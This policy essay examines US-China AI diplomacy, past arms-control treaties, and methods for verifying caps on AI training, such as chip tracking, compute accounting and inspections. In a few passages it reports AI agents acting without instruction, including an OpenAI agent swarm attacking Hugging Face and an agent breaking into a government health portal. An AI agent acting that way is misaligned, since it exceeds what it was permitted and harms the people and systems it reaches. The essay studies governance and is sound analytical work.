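The low cost of cutting CFCs helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. Chemical companies found substitutes and could profit from selling them. The American government calculated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that it would be worth the cost to the United States even if no other country did it. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma.

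Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018, they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. This worked because CFCs leave traces around the world that no government can hide, which AI training does not.

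### How much these cases show

Lists of treaties leave out most of the talks that failed, so they make agreement among a few states look easier than it was. In 1946, for example, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it offered to put them under international control once a system of inspection was in place, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The two countries first agreed to limit their missiles 26 years later, when five states had tested nuclear weapons. The delay had also made agreement possible, because by then there were satellites to monitor missiles and each side had enough weapons to destroy the other.

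That counts against the first claim in the case for acting soon, that agreement is achievable while few states are involved. But the history of New START suggests that a third large arsenal makes an agreement harder to renew. The two findings are compatible, because having few states involved may help once those states have other reasons to agree, but do little before then.

Treaties that began with a few states also tended to have other advantages. Warships were easy to count, the superpowers had allies who depended on them, and the CFC producers had substitutes to sell. The Montreal Protocol, which did best, also had the most founders. With so few cases, nobody can say how much of the success was due to the number of founders.

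The more commercially valuable AI becomes, the less it resembles these cases. Giving up a battleship saves a government money, but a government that gives up a frontier model may lose tax revenue, productivity and a leading industry. CFCs were commercial products too, but manufacturers could switch to substitutes because customers mostly cared whether their refrigerators worked. A company selling the most capable AI has no substitute that does the same job without the risk.

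The other difference is that AI models can be copied. Pakistan had a stolen centrifuge design but still needed years of engineering, and each plant had to be built separately. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Past treaties are therefore a better guide to controlling the hardware that trains new models than to controlling models that already exist. Export rules might slow someone like Khan from buying chips, but they wouldn't help if he had already downloaded the model.

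## AI diplomacy since 2023, by number of parties

Since 2023, governments have negotiated about AI in groups ranging from two states to the whole United Nations. The table lists the main results by number of parties. None of them limits how capable an AI system may become or how much compute a developer may use to train one.

| Agreement | Parties | US and China | Legal force | How anyone can check |
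|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK testing agreement (April 2024) | 2 | US only | None | Published results of joint tests |
| Geneva talks (May 2024) | 2 | Both | No agreement | Nothing to check |
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | 2 | Both | Political statement | No method |
| Incident channel and dialogue (September 2026) | 2 | Both | Political commitment | Each side can see whether the other uses the channel |
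| Shenzhen understanding on military AI (November 2026) | 2 | Both | Spoken only | No method |
| Network of AI safety institutes (November 2024) | 9 states and the EU | US only | None | Joint tests |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 states and the EU | Both | Political declaration | No method |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI (February 2026) | About 35 states | Neither | Political declaration | No method |
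| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 57 states and the EU negotiated it | US signed, China took no part | Binding on states that ratify it | Members' own reports |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | About 60 | China only | Political declaration | No method |
| New Delhi summit declaration (February 2026) | More than 80 | Both | Political declaration | No method |
| UN General Assembly resolutions (from 2024) | 193 | Both are UN members | Recommendations | No method |

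### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American export controls. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but neither offered a way to verify it. It was probably easy to make, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without orders. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, sees these two steps as a foundation. His *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* suggests quarterly meetings on dangers that neither government can handle alone, held in a neutral country, with working groups in between.

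The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva talks. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's state visit to the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". "Candid" is usually diplomatic language for disagreement. After the visit, the White House announced the channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

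The two governments described the result differently. According to the White House, both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't only about systems smarter than humans. In its statement, the Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and it would say only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". The difference in names matters little by itself, but a treaty would need a common definition of a frontier model or a training run, and that definition would decide what each country could build.

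Beijing may also want more from the talks than a way to report accidents. Chinese officials called them an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

Experts suggested to VOA what the channel might cover. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks and wanted both leaders to hear quickly about anything that affected nuclear command systems. Triolo added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A government that reports an accident may reveal what its newest models can do.

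Bessent's speech about exchanging testing methods followed on 10 November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions AI makes and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions (Frudd, in *Bessent*, 2026). If a targeting system made hundreds of small decisions in an hour, the first commitment would require a person to take part in each of them, while the second might only require a person to approve the operation.

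Neither government has said which rule it means or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. VOA reports that the understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. In Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but the quotation doesn't mention military decisions.

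The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement but is weaker in form, because both governments published the same commitment in 2024, whereas an American official described the 2026 one on television. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, the US secretary of war had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The announcement is consistent with the understanding, but it shows why someone would have to define "major".

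VOA had expected the next round of the dialogue to take place around the Shenzhen summit. Reports of the summit describe a conversation between the presidents but no separate dialogue session, so it is unclear whether the two governments met their own November deadline.

### Larger groups

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is still the broadest statement about the dangers of frontier AI that both the United States and China have signed. The 28 countries and the European Union that signed it acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks together, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China didn't sign the ministers' statement. But 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to set and state their own limits on tolerable risk, and not to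 develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits.

Declarations at later summits had more signatories but weaker commitments. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which relies on voluntary initiatives. This looks like the trade-off between breadth and depth that some treaty scholars describe, but other changes could also explain it. The hosts had moved the agenda from safety towards investment and development, and a new American administration took office between Seoul and Paris.

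The network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, does more technical work. It first met in November 2024 with ten members, not including China. The institutes have run joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same model. A future treaty would need common testing methods like these, though members have no duty to act on what they find.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the only binding text. Eleven other states, including the United States, took part in the negotiations. The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. It lets each state decide how to deal with private companies and exempts national security and defence, so a state could ratify it and still compete to develop AI as fast as before.

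The United Nations General Assembly has passed resolutions on AI since March 2024 and has created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States was one of two countries that voted against the panel's members in February 2026.

### Has the smaller group achieved more?

The United States and China have put less in writing together than larger groups of countries have. The two have published one statement about nuclear weapons and promised a channel whose purpose they still have to define. The larger groups have produced a binding convention, a shared scientific report, joint tests and a set of company promises, but nothing that would make the United States and China talk to each other during an emergency. The two-party talks have gone further on that, with the promised channel and perhaps a spoken understanding about military AI.

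This comparison is unfair to both sides because governments take different subjects to different groups. Military AI allows a closer comparison. In February 2026, 85 governments discussed it in A Coruña, Spain. About 35 signed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not. Nine months later, in Shenzhen, the two countries' leaders reportedly agreed to a rule on military AI. Negotiating without other countries may have made that easier, though the A Coruña declaration asked for different things and the Shenzhen understanding is unwritten.

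Efforts between two countries have also had very different results. The American and British safety institutes agreed to work together in April 2024 and published a joint test of a new Anthropic model seven months later. The United States and China took four times as long to get from their first talks to an agreed incident channel. The Americans and British had an easier task because allies already share secrets. Both efforts involved only two parties, so trust and common interests evidently explain more of the difference than the number of parties does.

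Trump has suggested that no other country is close to the United States and China in AI, Frudd reports. If he is right, there are only two leading states, the fewest an agreement can have. So far they have agreed only on a hotline, the least demanding kind of measure. The claim that agreement is achievable while the actors are few has therefore held for a hotline, but it is untested for a cap because neither government has proposed one.

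### What each side says about slowing down

Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly offered to slow AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and within days Trump described the fear of AI as a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Trump sounded less dismissive after Shenzhen, when he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and he still opposes what he calls globalist regulation.

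Bessent treats the race and the military understanding as separate matters, and says the United States must stay ahead in the race. The administration has also tightened the rules on chips. According to TechRadar, the Commerce Department has added restrictions on Chinese access to advanced processors through data centres abroad, where Chinese companies have rented them.

Xi has spoken of keeping AI under human control, but not of slowing it down. Chinese state media treat American talk of a slowdown as an attempt to stay ahead. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly on frontier AI and shut China out of AI governance. An editorial isn't a negotiating position, but the accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep export controls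 while the two countries negotiate.

### The developers' proposals

Amodei used to think a slowdown was impossible. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei argued in January 2026 that autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. By September, two things had changed his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to.

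Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
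3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which requires no government involvement. The second might break competition law, so Amodei wants governments to allow companies to discuss safety with each other. The third matters most for an international agreement, and he divides it into four levels of ambition, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause.

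The third level is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and Amodei offers the SALT missile talks as a model. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, whereas nobody can count a rate of self-improvement. From outside, a data centre training a successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. SALT is better evidence that bitter rivals can limit weapons they both fear. In an interview quoted by the blog post *Silly* (2026), Amodei himself called an agreed speed limit "very difficult" because of the military incentives to move ahead.

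Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, is mostly about American law. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He welcomes the incident hotline and repeats that the United States should not loosen its export controls. His five principles for legislation include a more concrete speed limit, under which developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one (Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Even if building each model took no time, this would allow about six generations a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

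A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of progress, as long as evaluators can watch from inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators in. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thinks they haven't given the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If a company hesitates to open its files to evaluators it has chosen, the Chinese and American governments will find it much harder to open theirs to each other.

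Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, although smaller experiments continue. Hours after the essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by going public less than two weeks earlier. A leading company has commercial reasons to favour rules that newcomers must also meet, but its employees may simply be worried. People who build frontier models had already signed a letter urging the American government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, according to the Center for American Progress, but the signers didn't say how.

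Amodei's language may make the third step harder. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, doubts that China would negotiate after Amodei called it authoritarian and a "grave danger" (*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*). He suggests starting instead with what both countries stand to lose.

**Slowing down alone.** The United States might not need China's agreement for a modest slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. If American companies held back each new model for six more months of testing, the gap might hardly change, because Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. Limits on American compute or on automated research would shrink the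 lead, but probably not eliminate it.

If this argument is right, the number of parties matters less for the first few months of a slowdown. The argument applies little to a longer slowdown, because Chinese developers can also advance on their own, as Gan assumes in modeling a fading lead. It could also make an agreement less likely, since a government that can slow down safely by itself has less need of a partner.

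### Interests and incidents

Some sceptics think the main obstacle to an agreement is that the United States and China want different deals, not the number of states involved. McGuire notes that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government can therefore imagine winning, and a binding limit would require both to give up that chance. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to use threats to get a deal that binds both countries. If he is right, this obstacle would remain even if no third country ever learned to build frontier AI.

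The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, claims that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat (NIPP, 2026). In its view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. The institute asserts this motive and supports it with analogies to the Soviet Union and to Germany after the First World War. But the two legal systems do differ, which is one reason American negotiators would insist on inspections.

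McGuire himself would go further than a hotline, and has written that the dialogue's goals should include agreements that somewhat constrain China's AI development, along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that this treats the talks too much like arms control. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would also begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Even that may be slow, because most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

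The best reply to the sceptics is that interests can change, and accidents seem to have changed them. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* discussed whether Anthropic's Mythos model had brought the United States and China back to talks on AI safety. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal. By the end of September, the two governments had agreed on a channel for such incidents. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, accidents would help by increasing the harm that both governments expect from a disaster, until the race becomes a stag hunt.

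The timing fits, but it is weak evidence, because the two governments had already discussed AI in 2024, before any of these incidents, and in September 2026 they were also trying to settle a trade dispute. The incidents have led to a way for the two governments to talk about accidents, but neither has offered to slow its AI development.

An accident can also strengthen the case for racing. Four months after OpenAI's agents carried out the best-known attack of the year, Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

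## Verification between two parties and among many

A cap on training would need a way to check compliance, which most AI agreements since 2023 lack. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

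Two rivals that agreed on a cap would first declare their data centres. Each would then look for large ones the other had left out, count the chips, check what the chips were doing, and talk to the data centres' staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of evidence for this work. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

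Several layers are better than one because each may catch violations that another misses. If each layer missed half of all violations, independently of the others, the six together would miss fewer than 2%, while the three that use people would miss about 12%. In practice, the layers would be less independent, because a government concealing a violation will try to hide it from all of them. The report, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, draws on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

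### Finding the data centres

A government can easily declare its data centres by asking its companies where they are, but the other side then has to check the list. Epoch AI recognises large AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. American substations are usually outdoors, while Chinese ones are often inside a building. When images aren't enough, Epoch AI searches for documents such as building permits, which may give an exact address.

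The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and the other xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the milestones their owners had announced. The comparison tests whether satellites can follow construction at a known site, but not whether they would reveal an unannounced one. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers.

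In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips over searching for hidden data centers. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. Searching may also become harder if scattered sites become able to train a model together, because no single site would stand out.

### Counting the chips

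Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure that none leave. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A in *AI 2040* would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with their government and accept inspections.

Later chips could report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip signals, and the time it took to answer would limit how far it could be from each server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Inspectors would learn only the chip's general location and wouldn't have to enter the building. But the method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher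 and Thiergart think chips would probably need better security to protect it.

Any count of chips also needs a reliable starting point, and sales records miss smuggled chips. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the plan calling its verification "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices and the inspectors, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

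Tracking chips involves other states even if only the United States and China sign the agreement, because someone would have to inspect factories in the supplier states. Friedman expects those states to demand exemptions, access to technology or security guarantees in return.

### Checking what the chips do

Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing, so Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a record of its work, and inspectors check that the record is true and that any unexplained computing time is not enough for a forbidden training run.

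A site with 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, its owner must account for 92% of that computing power. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest allowed under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, the owner must account for 99.92%. As better algorithms lower the thresholds, the owner's records must be more accurate. A state with ten such sites might be able to combine the unexplained time at all of them, which would raise the two requirements to 99.2% and 99.992%.

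Inspectors could check the records by repeating part of the work. If 1% of the records are false, re-running 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false record, regardless of the total number of records. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 0.08% of the site's work for the year, so inspectors would need to re-run about 3,800 records to have the same chance of finding it. Both figures assume that a false record always fails the test and an honest one always passes. Neither assumption is certain to hold, partly because an AI model can give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to deal with these problems but say the methods need more work.

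Neither government would hand its models to computers that the other controls. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have examined and that can run the checks without revealing secrets. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 1,000 chips for such a centre would cost about $31 million, 1% of what the chips at the inspected site cost. Buildings, staff and security would cost extra. Cankaya notes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that both the inspected site and the checking site need physical protection, and that moving confidential information between them is also a challenge.

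Inspectors could also install devices in the data centre. A network tap copies data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Power meters and other sensors help them estimate how much computing the site has done. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and its enclosure may destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods points out that a monitoring chip does less work than an AI chip, so it could be easier to make.

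Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. They could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. That connection would be fast enough for answering questions in text, but too slow for the constant exchange of results in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. Inspectors would still need access to the building.

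Some agreements would require tests of finished models too. Nvidia's chips already have a protected mode, called Confidential Computing, that could let two governments run a test they had both approved while keeping their secrets from each other. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a determined state. Baker and colleagues also warn that inspectors could prove that a model scored below a limit without anyone knowing whether the limit made the world safer.

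Engineers are now building small versions of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which uses network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing has fitted H100 servers with monitoring devices and lets a government-funded team attack them and publish the failures. These projects are more convincing than designs on paper, but a rack holds a few dozen chips and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Amodo also has a commercial interest in verification because it builds this equipment. Cankaya calls the field tiny and says it lacks money and skilled people.

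### Asking the staff

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so Baker and colleagues think governments could introduce them with relatively little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. Governments choose staff for secret projects partly for loyalty, so the chances may be lower. Whistleblowers would need protection from their own government as well as their employer. Better lie detectors could help interviewers, but governments could abuse them.

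The United States and China have begun to build some domestic oversight. Six American companies have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. But the analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese rules don't give an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory while it develops a model. Neither government would accept the findings of the other's auditors without checking them, but foreign inspectors could start from the auditors' records.

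### How soon it could work

| Source | What it covers | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections | Possible at once |
| Scher and Thiergart | One version of FlexHEG, added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test |
| Scher and Thiergart | Most other methods | Years of research first |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Little preparation |
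| Harack and colleagues | Rules for computing in data centres | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* | Technology for *AI 2040* | One to two years |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues, more optimistically, that inspectors who worked on site, examined hardware and questioned employees could already make secret training runs extremely difficult. Scher and Thiergart agree that inspectors' access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But states may reject inspections that reveal too much, as Coe and Vaynman found when they studied earlier arms talks. Most of the methods that are ready now are intrusive, and governments are least likely to accept those.

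For their five-year estimate, Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that training works well across scattered data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that inspectors must check even secret military uses of AI without exposing them. Under easier conditions, verification might be ready sooner. The main exception is AI-enabled weapons, for which they expect only limited verification even after five years. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen may therefore be harder to check than a cap on training.

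The one-to-two-year figure for *AI 2040* comes from *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, a brief summary that garbles another of the project's estimates. Friedman writes that the scenario takes about three years to go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement. The two timelines are compatible if developing the technology takes one to two years and installing it takes the rest of the three years. Friedman also reports that the AI Futures Project rates core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

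Temporary measures might cover part of the gap. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that limits on data flow, regular memory wipes and similar measures would take about a year to introduce, and that developers would need at least another year to work around them. That would give governments two years to prepare sturdier security features for the chips. The estimate assumes that AI systems cannot already invent new algorithms quickly.

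David Krueger, an AI researcher, would avoid much of the verification problem by closing the chip factories. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he told Canadian parliamentarians that this would be more robust than a complicated system of technical verification, and that there is no time to look for a perfect solution. A closed factory is easier to check than a computation, but existing chips would remain in use, so a halt would still need some way to monitor them.

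Governments can also start working on verification before they agree on any limits. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, compares approaches that rely on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers stress that the methods differ in maturity and that both sides would have to trust the research behind them.

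### What each new member adds to the work

Some verification costs hardly rise when an agreement gains members. Engineers need to design a network tap only once, for example, and a larger group can split the cost. Other costs depend on the number of sites, chips, members, or pairs of members.

| Cost grows with | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sites and chips | Visits, cameras, sensors, network taps, re-running work |
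| Members | Checking a state's first declaration, passing whistleblower laws, convincing its experts that the devices are safe |
| Pairs of members | Separate inspection teams, confidentiality agreements, disputes between two governments |

Suppose the United States and China have 90 large data centres between them, and eight more states with ten in total then join. A common inspectorate that visits every site once a year would make 100 visits instead of 90. If the members inspect one another and each insists on seeing every foreign site, they would make 900 visits instead of 90. A common inspectorate's workload therefore depends much less on the number of members than on where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping chips concentrated, for example through export controls, because fewer governments would then be crucial to verification.

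If an agreement has only two members, they can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and a common inspectorate would not reduce the number of visits. Once a third member joins, mutual inspection requires two visits to each site, while a common inspectorate requires one.

### False alarms

Inspectors will sometimes suspect a state that has done nothing wrong. Suppose that whoever watches a member has a 2% chance each year of raising a false alarm about it. With r such relationships, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

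1 − 0.98ʳ.

If a common inspectorate inspects each of n members, the number of inspection relationships, r, is n. If the members inspect each other instead, each inspects n − 1 others, so r = n(n − 1).

| Members | Common inspectorate: relationships | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Mutual inspection: relationships | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4% | 2 | 4% |
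| 5 | 5 | 10% | 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 18% | 90 | 84% |
| 30 | 30 | 45% | 870 | Almost 100% |

In the repeated game where any breach permanently restarts the race, a false alarm would be enough to end the agreement. Two members could then expect their agreement to last about 25 years. Ten members could expect theirs to last five or six years with a common inspectorate, but only 14 months if they inspected one another.

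The 2% rate is only an example, and the calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. Real inspectors may make the same mistake because they have seen the same satellite image or used the same sensor. If a member's nine inspectors always made the same mistakes, the chance of at least one false alarm among ten members would be 18% under either system. If one faulty device design set off every alarm at once, the chance would be 2%, but the inspectors would accuse all ten members in the same week.

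Members can reduce the risk of acting on a false alarm by requiring confirmation. Suppose ten members inspect one another but act only if at least two of the nine teams inspecting a state raise an alarm. If the teams' errors are independent, the chance that members act on a false alarm in a given year falls from 84% to 12%. This rule would let some real violations pass. If each team has a 30% chance of noticing a violation, at least one of the nine notices it 96% of the time, and at least two do 80% of the time, which is still far better than a single team. The extra teams are therefore useful if the members agree in advance how much evidence they need before they act.

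### A common inspectorate or mutual inspection

The closest models for a common inspectorate are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the IAEA's methods one by one with the needs of an AI agreement. Cameras, seals and visits could work for chips much as they do for nuclear material. Checking what a chip has computed is harder than weighing uranium, because the chip may look exactly the same after a forbidden job as it did before.

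A common inspectorate also helps states that can't inspect others themselves. Few governments have staff who can examine AI code or search a chip for hidden flaws. Under mutual inspection, the rest would probably have to rely on a richer ally. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes from past agencies that an AI body would need strong technical expertise of its own, because the technology changes so fast. It also notes that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help members with peaceful uses of the technology, which gives poorer states another reason to join.

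If a common inspectorate makes a mistake or one government gains influence over it, the other members may have no other evidence to rely on. The United States and China would both want to choose inspectors and might each reject the other's candidates. A reasonable compromise would be for the inspectorate to make the routine visits and for governments to pass it tips from their intelligence agencies. It could then investigate without each government sending its own team into the same data centre. The members would still have to decide who may see the evidence, since a government may not want to reveal how it obtained a tip.

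### More secrets and fewer hiding places

Each additional government with inspectors inside the laboratories could learn how to build the system that the agreement forbids. In the discussion of Plan A under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter suggested keeping Chinese officials permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that if researchers then discovered an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know about it and could run it in secret. Ten national teams in every laboratory would give ten governments that knowledge, so equipment that checks a narrow claim without revealing the underlying code is more valuable in a large agreement than in a small one.

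A larger group is also likely to argue more about evidence. In a two-party agreement, if the United States accuses China, the two governments have to settle the matter between themselves. Among ten members, allies may support an accusation they haven't examined or reject a sound one, and a valuable trading partner can hope that the others won't want to punish it.

The group would also have to decide who may switch off a suspect's chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt work in the data centres at any time. If each of ten members had that power, any one of them could shut down hospitals and banks that use AI, whether by mistake or because of a quarrel. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But if all ten had to approve, the state breaking the rules could veto action against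 itself.

New members can also create places to hide forbidden work. If membership gives a state access to advanced chips before it has competent regulators, a company or a foreign government might move such work there. Inspectors would need to visit a new member before the chips arrived.

A state that joins an agreement opens its data centres to inspection. A company banned from a large training run in one country would then have fewer places to try it, and inspectors could track chips across borders. The new member's intelligence agency may also have sources in countries where the others have none, and its engineers may recognise false records that others would accept. These gains are greatest when the new member already hosts many chips, as the United Arab Emirates soon may. A state with no large data centres and little intelligence to offer would add another government to disputes but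 do little to improve inspections.

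## Draft agreements and the terms offered to later entrants

The published proposals differ widely on what a state gets for joining an agreement, whether it can vote on the rules, and what the members will do if it refuses to join. Scher and colleagues have written a full treaty text for their proposed halt. The AI Futures Project presents its deal, Plan A, inside the *AI 2040* scenario, where many of its terms appear as events in the story. Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal borrows from nuclear controls. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation (an "IAEA for AI"), and only certified countries could import advanced chips (an "NPT for AI").

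| | Scher and colleagues | *AI 2040* (Plan A) | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | United States and China | United States and China | States that control chip exports |
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ceiling on capability that rises over time | National rules that meet a common standard |
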